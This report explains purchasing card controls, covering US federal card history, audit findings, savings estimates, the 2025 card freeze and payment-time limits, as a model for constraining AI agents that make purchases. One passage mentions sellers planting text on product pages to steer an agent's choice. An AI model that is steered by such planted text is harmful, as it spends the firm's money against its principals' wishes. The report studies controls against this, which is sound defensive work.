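# Purchasing card controls and what they teach about AI agents that spend a firm's money

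## Purchasing cards and the problem of delegated spending

A purchasing card is a charge card that a firm or public body gives an employee to buy goods and services for work without a purchase order. The organisation pays the bill. Most purchases on these cards are small and ordinary, such as toner, spare parts or a meeting room for an afternoon.

Before purchasing cards, small orders took more work than their value justified. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019), a US government office that needed stationery in the early 1980s sent a written request to a contracting officer, who reviewed it, collected the signatures, made the purchase and processed the paperwork. A card let the office buy directly from a local supplier. The government made cards available to all its agencies in 1989, and yearly spending on them rose from $527 million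 in fiscal 1993 to $19.5 billion in fiscal 2011.

Purchasing cards differ from two similar ways of paying for work expenses, travel cards and expense claims. A travel card covers transport, lodging and meals on official trips. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the federal card programme, explains in its *Travel Training* that with the most common federal type, the bank bills the employee, who owes the debt, and the agency reimburses only authorised expenses. An expense claim usually involves no company card. The employee pays with her own money, submits receipts and waits for the firm to refund what it accepts.

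The three differ in who is out of pocket while the organisation decides whether to approve the spending. If a firm rejects a hotel minibar charge on an expense claim, the employee has already paid for it and isn't reimbursed. With a purchasing card, the organisation already owes the money. According to GSA's *Purchase Training*, the course for federal cardholders and their reviewers, when an authorised cardholder buys something unauthorised, the government is liable for the charge and the agency has to take the matter up with the cardholder.

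### One $300 purchase

A card purchase involves the organisation whose money is spent, a cardholder, an approving official (usually the cardholder's supervisor) who reviews and accepts the transactions, a card administrator who opens accounts and sets their limits, a bank that issues the card, and a merchant. GSA's *Key Players in the Process* calls the administrator the "agency/organization program coordinator" and also lists the card brands, such as Visa, and the office that pays the bank's invoice.

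Suppose a cardholder in a federal office needs a $300 monitor for a new colleague. Many agencies require a manager's approval before each purchase, so she asks for that first. She checks that the office has the funds and that no rule requires her to use a particular supplier. She compares a few prices and briefly records the reason for her choice. The price is far below the micro-purchase threshold, which is the most federal buyers may spend on a purchase without seeking competing quotes.

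She orders from the merchant's website, which triggers the automatic checks. The administrator has set a single-transaction limit on her account, which caps any one charge, and a cycle limit, which caps the total for the monthly billing period. The administrator may also have blocked some merchant category codes, the four-digit codes for a seller's line of business. A charge over either limit fails at the point of sale. Hers goes through, the bank pays the merchant, and she enters the purchase in her log.

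When the monitor arrives, someone other than the cardholder should inspect and sign for it. GSA asks for this independent acceptance "when possible" and for a written explanation when it isn't. Because monitors are easy to steal, the cardholder also passes the details to the staff who keep the property records.

The bank sends the cardholder a statement once a month. She usually has three to five days to match each charge to a receipt, add the accounting codes and mark anything she doesn't recognise. She has 90 days from the transaction date to dispute a charge with the bank, unless her agency sets another period. The statement then goes to the approving official, who looks through the receipts and the log, asks about anything odd and signs. The billing office pays the bank one sum covering many purchases.

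By then the monitor may have been on the colleague's desk for weeks. The approving official may have agreed beforehand to buying a monitor, but saw the receipt only after the merchant had been paid.

### Why the organisation can't simply look

Delegated spending is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal (here, the organisation whose money it is) gives a task to an agent, who knows things the principal doesn't and has her own interests. Since "agent" now also means a kind of software, "delegate" is a clearer word for whoever does the spending.

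Even when the purchase is a $300 computer monitor, the delegate knows much more about it than the principal does. She knows whether the old monitor really broke, whether the shop down the road had the same one for $220, and whether her cousin owns the shop she used. The principal sees only a line on a card statement. The Congressional Research Service points out that these statements are rarely itemised; they usually give a merchant's name and an amount. To learn what the $300 bought, the approving official needs the receipt, which normally comes from the cardholder.

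Some organisations have relied even more on the cardholder's word. GAO's *Audit Guide* (2003), a manual from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes US Navy instructions that required approving officials to presume every transaction on a statement was proper unless the cardholder told them otherwise in writing. The officials still had to look for blatantly improper charges, but the presumption left them relying mostly on the person whose spending they were reviewing.

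A delegate's interests can differ from the principal's without being criminal. She may want a better monitor than the job requires, prefer a familiar shop, or not want to spend an afternoon comparing prices. GSA gives the example of a $500 designer fountain pen bought when good pens cost $50 or less. The buyer might sincerely believe that the office needs a pen.

Monitoring card purchases also takes labour, and the size of the federal programme shows how much. In fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025, the programme handled more than 82 million transactions through 4.2 million accounts. By GSA's count, agencies spent $39.4 billion and earned $471 million in refunds from the banks. GSA's *Statistics and Reports* puts the average transaction at $480. If someone spent five minutes checking each transaction, enough to read the receipt but not to find out whether the office needed the purchase,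 the work would take about 6.8 million hours a year, or about 3,300 people working full-time.

Those totals include travel cards and fleet cards (for fuel and vehicle upkeep), so they overstate the purchasing card programme by a good deal. Nearly 3 million of the accounts were individually billed travel accounts, according to GSA's *RFI* (2026), a request for information sent to possible future contractors. In fiscal 2012, GSA counted about 289,000 purchasing cardholders among 3.5 million cardholders of all kinds, but their cards carried $16.8 billion of the $29.3 billion spent, more than half. Those shares may well have changed since.

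### What the organisation can do instead

A principal that can't watch everything can still influence what the delegate does. It can set limits that block some purchases whatever the delegate intends. It can require approval, which adds a second person's judgement. It can monitor spending by reading statements or searching the transaction data for odd patterns. It can punish misuse, for which GSA lists consequences ranging from counselling and a reprimand to loss of the card, dismissal and prosecution. It can also choose its delegates carefully or appoint fewer of them.

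The federal programme makes modest use of that last option. It does not consider a purchasing cardholder's personal credit history, and any authorised employee who has purchases to make and completes the training is eligible. The programme does no vetting of its own and relies mostly on the organisation's hiring and promotion. If the organisation hires and promotes trustworthy people, its cardholders will mostly be trustworthy too.

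Monitoring and penalties only work together, and a little arithmetic shows why. Call the delegate's gain from a personal purchase *g*, the chance that someone catches it *p*, and the cost to her of being caught *L*. If she is purely self-interested and doesn't mind risk, she will hold back when

*p* × *L* > *g*.

Say the purchase is a $300 pair of headphones and reviewers catch one such purchase in twenty. To deter her, being caught then has to cost her more than $6,000. Losing her job would probably cost her that much, but a reprimand might not. If nobody reads the receipts, *p*, the chance of being caught, is close to zero, and even a severe penalty deters very little. A senior GAO official similarly told the Senate, in testimony quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that opportunities for fraud arise when cardholders know that nobody is properly reviewing their purchases.

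This is a crude model of a person. Most employees wouldn't take the headphones at any value of *p*, and the formula doesn't cover honest mistakes, which training and clear rules should prevent better than threats. But it does explain why a harsher policy can't make up for a lack of reviewers.

### Stopping a purchase and finding it later

Auditors distinguish between preventive and detective controls. Preventive controls, such as transaction limits, blocked merchant codes and advance approval, stop bad purchases before payment. Detective controls find bad purchases afterwards, as when a cardholder reconciles her statement or an auditor searches a year of data for charges made on public holidays.

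The approving official's monthly review has features of both preventive and detective controls. It takes place before the organisation pays the bank but after the bank has paid the merchant. GSA warns that if the cardholder can't return an unapproved item, the government must pay for it and recover the amount from the cardholder. The review is therefore a detective control for the purchase itself, though it can prevent later unapproved purchases if cardholders expect someone to check.

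The kind of bad purchase a control is meant to catch also matters. GAO uses three terms for these purchases that recur throughout the US audit record.

A fraudulent purchase is an unauthorised purchase made for personal gain, such as a cardholder buying power tools for his own home. GAO generally writes "potentially fraudulent" until a court has convicted someone. Outside parties can also commit fraud, as when a merchant deliberately bills for services it never provided.

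An improper purchase is meant for the organisation's use but breaks a law, regulation or internal policy. A common example is the split purchase, in which a cardholder divides one purchase into several charges to keep each under a limit. This is improper even if the office needed every item. In one of GAO's examples, a cardholder bought about $17,000 worth of boots in eight transactions in one day.

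A purchase is abusive when the item is permitted but the terms are excessive or the need is doubtful. GAO's example is a cardholder who bought Bose bedside clock radios at $349 each when other models cost about $15.

The clock radios are hard to catch automatically because nothing in the payment data is wrong. A $349 charge at an electronics shop can pass the limits and the merchant code check, and the receipt will match the statement to the cent. To object, somebody has to know roughly what a clock radio costs and ask why the office needs an expensive one. The power tools are easier to condemn, but they might get through as well. Many offices have good reason to shop at a hardware store, and the merchant code identifies the seller's line of business but doesn't show whether an employee took the drill home.

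### When the delegate is software

In this report, an AI agent is software built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that acts on a firm's behalf, including by making purchases. An employee might ask one to find and order a $300 monitor. The software searches shops, compares monitors, fills in the delivery address and pays, perhaps without anyone checking the order first.

The firm then faces the familiar problem of delegated spending. The software has processed product pages that nobody at the firm has read. Its choice may differ from what the employee wanted because the request was vague, the model made an error, or a seller planted text on a page to steer it. Somebody could check each step, but the firm would then lose much of the time it hoped to save.

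Card controls are an obvious way to limit what an AI agent spends. Merchants already accept cards, so a firm doesn't need a new way to pay, and some payment companies now offer cards meant for AI agents. A card limit also operates outside the agent's software, so the firm can rely on it without understanding the model. If the cap is $300, a $3,000 charge should fail no matter why the model attempted it.

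Other parts of the system depend more heavily on the delegate being a person. A cardholder who misuses her card could lose her salary and reputation and possibly get a criminal record, and that threat deters some of the misuse that reviewers have no time to look for. It is hard to say what *L* would be for an AI agent.

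## What cards save in processing costs and which checks they remove

A purchase order costs more to process than a card purchase because more people handle it, most of them before the supplier is paid. If an office orders a $300 monitor by purchase order, a contracting officer who won't use the monitor picks the supplier and issues the order. After the monitor and invoice arrive, the finance office checks that the order, delivery record and invoice agree (a three-way match) and pays that single bill. With a card, the office that wants the monitor does nearly all of this itself.

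| Check | With a purchase order | With a card |
|---|---|---|
| Does the office need it, and do the rules allow it? | A contracting officer reviews the request before ordering | The cardholder decides, sometimes with a supervisor's prior approval; the approving official reviews the purchase after the merchant has the money |
| Is the price fair? | The contracting officer compares suppliers | The cardholder judges the price; for small purchases nobody has to collect competing quotes |
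| Does the office have the funds? | The office confirms this before the request goes in | The office still confirms this before buying |
| Did the goods arrive? | Finance looks for a delivery record before paying | A second person should still sign, but the merchant's payment doesn't depend on it |
| Is the bill right? | Finance checks each invoice before paying | The cardholder checks a monthly statement after the merchant has the money |

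The biggest change is that card purchases no longer go through a contracting officer. GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2004), testimony to the Senate, points out that supervisors, and in some cases the cardholders themselves, authorise these purchases instead of an independent official. Control therefore depends mostly on the approving official's monthly review.

Cards also create a searchable record of every purchase, which paper never provided. According to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996), agencies that used the banks' electronic data found the records more complete and easier to follow than paper files. Postal inspectors wrote software that let a few people search thousands of transactions remotely. Cards therefore weaken the checks made before payment and make later checks easier, but someone still has to do those later checks.

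### How the 1994 reforms spread the cards

For the first few years after 1989, agencies mostly kept the cards inside their procurement offices, which limited the savings. In 1993 the National Performance Review, a Clinton administration project to make government cheaper and simpler, estimated that putting half of all small purchases on cards would save $180 million a year.

Congress then passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which created a micro-purchase threshold of $2,500 (since raised). Purchases below the threshold didn't require competing quotes and were exempt from the Buy American Act and some small-business rules. The law also allowed agencies to let people who weren't procurement officials make these purchases.

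Executive Order 12931, which President Clinton signed that October, directed agency heads to expand card use and give micro-purchase authority to programme offices, the parts of an agency that carry out its work, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December an interim procurement rule made the card the preferred way to make micro-purchases.

GAO reported that federal card purchases rose from about 271,000 in fiscal 1990 to more than 4 million in fiscal 1995. The number of accounts grew from 83,000 in 1994 to a peak in 2000 of 500,000, 586,000 or 670,000, depending on the tally of federal data. Even on the lowest count, nearly 16% of federal employees held a card, compared with between 2% and 4% of employees at six large defence contractors that GAO asked.

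### Where the savings figures come from

In 1994 an interagency group called the Purchase Card Council compared the labour cost of purchase orders and card purchases at 17 federal organisations, from the first request to the final payment. The card was cheaper at all 17, by an average of about $54 per transaction, but individual savings ranged from $1.42 to more than $142. GAO reported these results without verifying the cost data behind them. It concluded that no single figure could reliably measure savings across the government, although several agencies used the $54 average.

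Most of the studies that agencies ran for themselves counted the time that programme staff spent helping with purchase orders, but only about half counted the time those staff spent placing card orders or reconciling statements. Cards move work from the procurement office to the programme office, so leaving out that time makes them look cheaper than they are. None of the studies counted the refunds that banks pay agencies on card spending, which makes cards look more expensive than they are.

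Individual agencies' estimates varied widely. The Department of Agriculture estimated that a purchase order cost $77 to process and a card purchase $32, and expected automation to cut the card cost to $17. The Postal Service estimated a saving of only about $22, with $15.65 from labour and the rest from cheaper payment. The Army Audit Agency claimed a saving of $92 in a study that the Defense Department cited when it made cards mandatory for nearly all micro-purchases.

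Outside government, the most widely used figures come from Richard Palmer and Mahendra Gupta, who have surveyed card users for many years, later under the name RPMG Research. Their *2003 Purchasing Card Benchmark Survey Results* drew on 579 organisations that already used cards, reached through 19 financial institutions and an association of card administrators. A later report of theirs, as summarised by the payments news site PYMNTS, put the cost of a paper purchase order at $89.99 and that of a card purchase at $20.14. The difference is close to the $69 that *U.S. Government Use of Commercial Card Technology* (Palmer, Gupta and Dawson, 2010) called the best estimate for the federal government, citing Palmer and Gupta's earlier work.

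These costs are self-reported, and the sample leaves out anyone who tried cards and gave them up. Card companies also benefit from reports of large savings. Visa promoted the 2005 edition of the survey in a leaflet claiming that participants saved more than $28 billion a year.

Other surveys found similar figures. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a survey funded by the accountants' body AICPA put the cost of processing a purchase at $91 by traditional methods and $15 by card. City and county officials reported about $111 and $29 in American City & County's *The State of the P-Card*. The agreement makes the figures somewhat more credible, but both surveys again relied on card users to estimate their own costs. Nobody seems to have timed a random sample of purchases under each procedure.

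GSA's much larger number comes from the same kind of estimate. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) repeats GSA's claim that the programme saves about $1.8 billion a year. A letter in the same report from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, gives the figure as $2 billion. GSA has explained a similar total, $1.7 billion, as a saving of $70 on each card purchase that replaces a written purchase order. Dividing $1.8 billion by $70 gives 25.7 million purchases, almost exactly the number of federal card purchases that Palmer and colleagues count for 2008.

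So the total appears to be one estimate of savings per purchase multiplied by the number of government card purchases. An earlier claim of $1.4 billion, in American City & County's *GSA SmartPay Takes Billions of Taxpayer Savings Seriously*, fits the same calculation with the old estimate of $54 per purchase. The number of purchases hardly changed between 2002 and 2008, which suggests that most of the apparent growth in savings came from raising the per-purchase estimate.

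The multiplication also assumes that every card purchase would otherwise have needed a paper purchase order. GAO had warned in 1996 that cards partly replaced petty cash and charge accounts held with regular suppliers. The comparison with paper is also weak once an office can send its purchase orders electronically.

### Time saved and money saved

Saved staff time is worth money only if the organisation stops paying for those hours or gets something useful from them instead. GSA was careful in its letter to GAO to say that cards help agencies "avoid" processing costs.

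In the 1990s, some of the staff time that cards saved probably did reduce spending, because the government was cutting jobs. A 1994 law set a goal of eliminating 272,900 federal jobs, with procurement and finance staff among the main targets, and more than 160,000 were gone by September 1995. The Department of the Interior told GAO that its procurement workforce had shrunk by 12% since 1993 and that the card had helped it cope. The Social Security Administration, which expected to lose about a third of its finance staff in one year, said much the same.

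But the government had decided on the job cuts as a separate policy. The cards made the cuts easier to bear, and it's hard to say how many of the jobs would have survived without the cards. Agriculture's saving is clearer, because it closed a payment system that had cost $400,000 a year. The benefit in Visa's leaflet is the "reduction and redeployment" of resources, but these are two different results. Moving a clerk to more useful work helps the organisation, but her salary stays in the budget.

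### How much loss would cancel the saving

Suppose an organisation moves *N* purchases from purchase orders to cards. If an order costs *O* to process and a card purchase costs *C*, it saves *N* × (*O* − *C*). Suppose also that weaker checks add losses equal to a share *r* of spending. With an average purchase value of *V*, those losses come to *N* × *r* × *V*. Setting the two equal and cancelling *N* gives the break-even loss rate:

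*r* = (*O* − *C*) / *V*

With a $50 saving on a $400 purchase, *r* is 12.5%. A hundred such purchases save $5,000 in processing on $40,000 of spending, so the card loses its advantage only if fraud, error and waste rise by $5,000. That is equivalent to losing the full value of one purchase in eight when a purchase order would have prevented the loss. The federal averages of the mid-1990s, a $54 saving on a $375 purchase, give 14.4%. By 2008 the average purchase had grown to $779, and with the $69 estimate of the saving, *r* falls to 8.9%.

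These margins are large enough to explain why a sensible organisation might tolerate some misuse, but they depend heavily on the size of the purchase. According to GAO, purchases above $2,500 made up 3% of federal card transactions and 44% of the money spent in the year to June 2006. Those purchases averaged roughly $10,000 each. A $50 saving on a $10,000 purchase disappears once added losses reach 0.5%, so the case for dropping checks on small purchases such as toner doesn't extend to large ones such as servers.

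The added loss is unknown. In 1996 GAO found no evidence that the growth of cards had increased abuse. In 2008 it found many bad purchases but had not designed the audit to estimate their total.

The formula also omits the discount a central buyer might negotiate by combining many small purchases. In fiscal 2002 six agencies spent nearly $3 billion by card with suppliers that each received more than $1 million. GAO calculated that a 10% discount from those suppliers would have saved up to $300 million a year. Some agencies had negotiated such discounts while still paying by card, but somebody has to study the spending data and bargain. *Purchase Cards Cut Red Tape but Not Spending*, from the government watchdog group POGO, notes that agencies in a later GAO study hesitated to put more staff time into this work.

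Cards earn bank refunds and can save time. Refunds across all federal card types came to $488 million in fiscal 2023, or about 1.3% of eligible spending, according to GAO's figures. In a Department of Veterans Affairs trial in the 1990s, paying by card for books and tools shortened veterans' wait for rehabilitation services by an average of 22 days, a benefit that no processing-cost estimate includes.

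### Interior and the price of preapproval

The same arithmetic applies to a single check. If prior approval of a $400 purchase takes $10 of staff time, it has to prevent losses equal to 2.5% of spending on such purchases to cover its cost.

The Department of the Interior had given its cardholders blanket authority for most purchases under the micro-purchase threshold, so they didn't have to document a request or anyone's prior approval. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* recommended that Interior require both records, with preapproval for purchases that cardholders initiate themselves. In May 2017 Interior replied that these requirements would cost more than they would save taxpayers.

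GAO accepted that preapproval could be difficult for staff in the field, but said an agency could define "broad, but not unlimited, preauthorizations". A hypothetical example is letting a park ranger buy repair materials up to a set amount without asking each time. Interior declined to act, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

GAO's summary of the dispute contains no cost estimate from Interior and no GAO estimate of the losses that preapproval would prevent. GAO's compromise still seems the better position, because a standing authorisation costs almost nothing per purchase and gives a reviewer something to compare the purchase with. GSA had made a milder version of Interior's complaint in 2008, when it objected to any suggestion that every purchase needs prior approval and independent receipt. It wanted agencies to weigh those checks against the item's value, the risk and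 the cost.

### The 2025 freeze

In February 2025 the federal government reversed three decades of encouraging card use. GSA cut the limit on its own employees' cards to $1 and asked, but could not require, the heads of 15 other agencies to reduce their limits and the number of cards. According to Federal News Network's *VA gets GSA request to slash total number of employees*, the request to Veterans Affairs allowed higher purchasing limits for up to 0.1% of the workforce. That was fewer than 500 people, in a department with about 12,000 cardholders. The department replied that all its cards would keep working, with no new limits, while it did its own review.

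An executive order of 26 February then told agencies to freeze employees' credit cards for 30 days, as far as the law allowed. GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025) says the freeze covered purchasing and travel cards but not fleet cards, and ended on 28 March without an extension. GSA still told agencies to keep reducing the number of cards to the minimum they needed, and from August it wanted monthly counts of cards with limits above $1.

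The order exempted disaster relief and other services that an agency head considered critical. Agency heads could add exceptions in consultation with their team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting initiative. *Elon Musk's DOGE slapped a $1 limit on government credit cards* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the order also exempted law enforcement and the military. However, an Army spokesperson said that the limit on all government purchasing cards had dropped to $1 (Ma, 2025, *DOGE's $1 card freeze hits research on lifesaving military gear*). The Army sought an exception to keep paying genealogists who help identify soldiers' remains.

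Agencies applied the policy unevenly. By late March, Interior had cancelled or limited 18,636 purchasing cards, the most of any department, while Agriculture had kept 10,679 of the 12,488 it had reviewed, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Most reports of disruption came from unnamed employees. Ivanova collects several: Environmental Protection Agency staff couldn't buy liquid nitrogen to store samples, a Food and Drug Administration laboratory was running out of pipette tips, and Social Security offices couldn't create shipping labels. The break-even formula also leaves out the cost of disrupting expensive work for lack of cheap items like these.

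GSA objected that the press was relying on anonymous sources without enough context. It described the $1 limit as a common way to reduce risk and said its approval process would let mission-critical purchases through promptly. A $1 limit stops nearly all misuse of a card, but it also sends every legitimate purchase back to a queue for permission, and cards were supposed to remove the cost of that step.

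No public evaluation appears to have measured what the freeze saved or cost. GSA's totals for all card types show that spending was almost flat, at $39.7 billion in fiscal 2024 and $39.4 billion in fiscal 2025. Dividing spending by the average transaction size suggests that transactions fell by about 9%, from 90 million to 82 million. Refunds fell by $35 million. The figures don't show how much of this was due to the freeze rather than other changes that year, or whether agencies bought less, placed fewer but larger orders, or went back to paperwork.

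EPA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal auditor, recorded no card audit or review for fiscal 2025 in its *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Commerce OIG assessed risk but did not audit that year's transactions. At Social Security, the reorganisation that followed the order interrupted an existing control, the required reports on card violations. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration Charge Card Program Risk Low* (2026) found that the agency had not filed them for the year, and the agency's card coordinator blamed the reorganisation.

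## Limits enforced at the moment of payment

GSA could cut the spending limit on its employees' cards to $1 in 2025 without collecting the cards, because the issuing bank must approve every payment. The bank decides within seconds, while the buyer waits. At that point it can block a $3,000 charge on a card with a $500 limit, but it usually can't tell whether the charge is for a monitor or a games console.

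### From the merchant's request to the reply

When the federal cardholder orders a $300 monitor online, the shop sends the price and her card details to its own bank, the acquirer. The acquirer sends an authorisation request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued her card. According to Increase, whose software lets other firms issue cards, the issuer can approve the full amount, approve a smaller one if the merchant supports that, or decline with a reason.

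The request is short. *Issuing for agents*, a guide to cards for AI agents from the payments company Stripe, includes a sample request with the amount and the merchant's name, category code, city and country. A longer sample adds checks on the billing address and security code, and a fraud risk score. The issuer combines these fields with its own records of the card's status, limits and spending so far.

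Issuers differ in the details, but a typical decision looks like this:

```
on a request for (card, amount, merchant, category, country):

    if card is not active                         -> decline
    if amount > funds available                   -> decline
    if amount > single-transaction limit          -> decline
    if amount + spent this cycle > cycle limit    -> decline
    if category is blocked                        -> decline
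    if card has a merchant list
         and merchant is not on it                -> decline
    if country is blocked                         -> decline
    if the firm's own rule refuses the charge     -> decline

    hold the amount
    approve
```

A charge has to pass every test, so the order of the tests affects only which reason for a decline the issuer records. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* lists separate reasons for an inactive card and for insufficient funds, but a single reason, "spending controls", covers both limits and blocked categories. An administrator who wants to know why a purchase failed may have to compare it with the card's settings.

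"Spent this cycle" has to include charges that the issuer has approved but the merchant hasn't yet collected. Otherwise a cardholder could exceed her monthly limit by shopping quickly. Stripe counts both uncollected and collected charges, though the total can lag by up to 30 seconds, according to *Issuing spending controls*. If $500 remains in the cycle and two $400 charges arrive ten seconds apart, they might both pass.

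A firm can set limits on a person as well as on a card. At Stripe, a cardholder's limit covers all her cards, and Stripe enforces the lowest limit that applies. Spending on a lost card counts toward the replacement's limit, so she can't get a fresh monthly allowance by reporting her card lost.

The firm's own rule, the last test in the pseudocode, runs on the firm's computers. Stripe gives them two seconds to answer, according to its *Issuing real-time authorizations*, and applies a default setting if they don't. The firm therefore has to choose in advance whether a breakdown at its end should block every purchase or let them all through. Two seconds is long enough for software to check a list of approved suppliers, but a manager who wants to consider the purchase has to do so beforehand. Slash, another card provider, offers its enterprise customers the same kind of test, as its *Authorization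 Webhook Overview* explains.

### Choosing the limits

Federal cards use a smaller set of controls. Besides the two spending limits and the category blocks, GSA's *Agency/Organization Program Coordinators (A/OPCs) Purchase Training* lists a cap on the number of transactions per day or month. Administrators can change these settings at any time, so an agency can keep a card's limit low and raise it for an unusual purchase.

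Organisations have often set limits far above what cardholders spend. GAO found two related organisations that had given more than 1,700 employees monthly limits of $20,000 or more. Together these employees could have spent over $34 million a month, but they spent about $6 million, or roughly $3,500 each. The average cardholder could have spent more than five times her usual amount before the bank refused a charge.

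Stripe's defaults protect firms against this kind of neglect. If a firm sets no limit on a new card, Stripe applies one of $500 a day. It also refuses any single charge above $10,000 unless the firm asks it to remove that cap.

Limits can fail for technical reasons too. Stripe warns that the card network sometimes approves a charge Stripe has declined, because Stripe's response didn't reach the network. GAO advised auditors to find out whether bank staff could manually override transaction limits and category blocks. An auditor who checks only the settings would miss both problems.

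Declined charges are useful evidence. If a cardholder is declined three times at the same jeweller in an afternoon, the firm has lost nothing, but somebody should probably ask her about it. Federal administrators can find such attempts in the bank's exception report, which GSA describes as a way to track misuse and identify cardholders who need training. The report may be incomplete, because some refusals happen before the request reaches the issuer's systems.

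### What the issuer can't see

Stripe's sample request has no list of items. If one shop sells monitors, games consoles and gift cards at $300 each, the issuer receives the same information whichever one the buyer chooses.

Even a complete list of the items bought wouldn't show what they were for, because card networks carry no information about the office's needs or the cardholder's intentions.

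A single hotel charge can hide prohibited purchases. In one case GAO describes, officials said hotels had permission to bill only for conference rooms and audiovisual equipment. GAO's auditors obtained the detailed bills and found about $7,000 of prohibited breakfasts, lunches and snacks. A block on restaurants wouldn't have stopped these purchases, because the hotels sold the food along with the rooms.

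The issuer may not learn who the seller is. Small merchants often take payment through companies such as PayPal, which own the merchant account and process orders for many sellers. Envision Xpress' *GPC Frequently Asked Questions*, a supplier's guide for government cardholders, points out that such payments hide the merchant's name and so get around blocks on merchant categories. GSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls these transactions high-risk and recommends paying another way. There is no government-wide rule, so some agencies ban them and others allow them when the cardholder can't find an alternative.

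### Why a merchant category code is a coarse filter

There are about 600 merchant category codes. The acquirer assigns a merchant its code when the merchant first accepts cards, based on the merchant's main line of business. Some codes are easy to block. An accounting firm, for example, loses very little by refusing charges under 0742, the code for veterinary services.

A general retailer is harder to control by merchant code. *MCC 5310*, a reference page from the payment company PXP, describes code 5310 as covering discount stores, which sell clothing, housewares and accessories. Suppose an office buys storage boxes and cleaning cloths from one of these stores. Blocking the code would force the office to find another supplier, but allowing it would also let a cardholder buy herself a coat. A $100 limit would rule out coats over $100, but no setting based on the code can distinguish a cheaper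 coat from the storage boxes.

The same weakness affects spending reports. *Federal Strategic Sourcing Initiative (FSSI) for Office Supplies (OS2)*, federal guidance on tracking them, warns that category reports can't accurately isolate office supply purchases, because most merchants sell more than one kind of product.

The codes follow an international standard, but Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes* notes that each acquirer can categorise merchants differently. A cardholder might therefore be able to pay at one shop but not at a similar shop with a different code. GSA tells merchants with the wrong code to contact Visa or Mastercard. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) has rules for merchants that must have more than one code. Those rules may separate the parts of a business, but the code still doesn't identify the items bought.

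A firm can use the codes to block a list of categories and allow the rest, or to allow a list and block the rest. A block list suits an office manager who buys many different things, though it lets through any category that nobody thought to add. An allow list is better for somebody with a narrow job, such as a mechanic who buys only vehicle parts. An allow list will sometimes refuse a legitimate purchase from a seller with an unexpected code.

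Stripe lets a firm cap spending in one category, but that cap doesn't block the others. If a firm's only control is an $80 limit on each car hire charge, the cardholder can still spend more than that at a jeweller. To block other categories, the firm also needs an allow list.

### After the approval

Approval reserves the money, and the merchant collects it in a second step called capture. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, capture normally happens within 24 hours, though hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. Spending limits and card status don't apply at capture, so a firm that freezes a card at noon will still pay for a purchase that the issuer approved at eleven.

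The final amount can also differ from the approved one. In one example in Stripe's guide, the issuer authorises $75 and the merchant collects $92. A restaurant may add a tip, or a supplier may charge the wrong amount. Either can take a card over its limit.

Hotels and fuel pumps have special procedures because the final price is unknown at the start. A hotel may authorise $100 at check-in and later request another $20 for room service. The firm can refuse the extra $20, but the original approval stands. Stripe receives a $1 request from a US fuel pump, holds $100 by default, and corrects the amount when the driver has finished.

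Some charges arrive without any approval. Stripe's *The Transaction object* notes that acquirers can force a capture in some cases. The firm can dispute both these charges and overcharges, and Stripe allows 110 days to submit a dispute. Someone must first notice the difference by comparing what the issuer approved with what the merchant took.

Itemised data usually arrives after approval, if at all. The industry sorts transaction data into three levels. Level 1 contains little more than the total, the date and the merchant's name and location. Level 2 adds details such as sales tax. Level 3 lists the products, with quantities and unit prices, and would show whether a $300 charge was for a monitor.

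Merchants don't have to provide that detail, which Stripe describes as optional information they may supply at capture. Purchase details are more useful on fleet cards, where, according to GSA, Level 3 data shows exactly what a driver bought at a petrol station. On the federal programme, most of the bank's reports update two or three days after a transaction, and some only at the end of the billing cycle. The data can then support a review or a dispute, but it comes too late for anyone to refuse the purchase.

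### What spend-management platforms add

Spend-management software, which links company cards to purchase requests, budgets and expense records, supplies some of the information that the authorisation request lacks. The employee explains what she wants and why before the purchase, and provides a receipt afterwards.

Brex, a prominent example, now belongs to the bank Capital One, which agreed in January 2026 to buy it for $5.15 billion, about half in cash and half in shares (Bloomberg, *Capital One Agrees to Acquire Fintech Brex for $5.1 Billion*, 2026). The sale closed on 7 April at a price 58% below Brex's peak valuation of $12.3 billion (Liyanage, *Capital One's $5.15B Brex Deal Closes*, 2026). Brex says its founder, Pedro Franceschi, remains chief executive. Capital One had already bought Discover, so it now owns a bank, a card network and the software firms use to control their cards.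 Firms can also build their own controls using the underlying card-issuing services, which Stripe and Increase sell.

**Requests and budgets.** A cycle limit covers one card, but a budget usually covers a team. Ten employees with $500 limits can together spend $5,000, even if the team has only $2,000. A platform can check each request against the team's remaining budget and set the money aside when a manager approves the request. It can also attach a reference number to the card, so that a later charge can be traced to the request.

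A virtual card is a card number without a physical card, and a firm can create one for a single purchase. GSA describes virtual cards that work for a limited time and up to a limited amount, and that may be restricted to one merchant. It also offers single-use accounts whose limit equals the approved payment, which prevents the merchant from charging more.

The main advantage of virtual cards is that their settings can be much tighter. An ordinary card's limits must cover everything its holder might buy in a month, but a virtual card for a $300 monitor has to cover only that order. A thief who copies the number afterwards therefore gets very little.

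A merchant lock depends on correctly identifying the merchant. Stripe's own lock by merchant number is still in limited testing, though a firm can write a rule that compares the merchant's name with the one on the request. That rule may refuse a legitimate charge if the supplier bills through a payment processor. The lock also works best with a specialist seller, because at a general retailer a card created for a $300 monitor can also be used to buy a $300 games console.

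GSA also offers a "ghost card" for regular suppliers. The agency assigns an account number to one merchant, and several authorised employees order through it. The agency then has fewer accounts to oversee, but it needs a separate record of who ordered what.

**Policy as rules.** Platforms can also turn parts of a firm's written spending policy into automatic tests. A test can run only once the information it needs is available, as these invented examples show.

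| Policy | Earliest useful check | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase over $500 | At authorisation | The amount |
| Buy software only from approved suppliers | At authorisation | The merchant's name, if it bills directly |
| No alcohol with meals | After payment | An itemised receipt |
| Don't buy what the firm already has | At the request | Stock or licence records |
| Buy only what the work requires | At the request | The opinion of somebody who knows the work |

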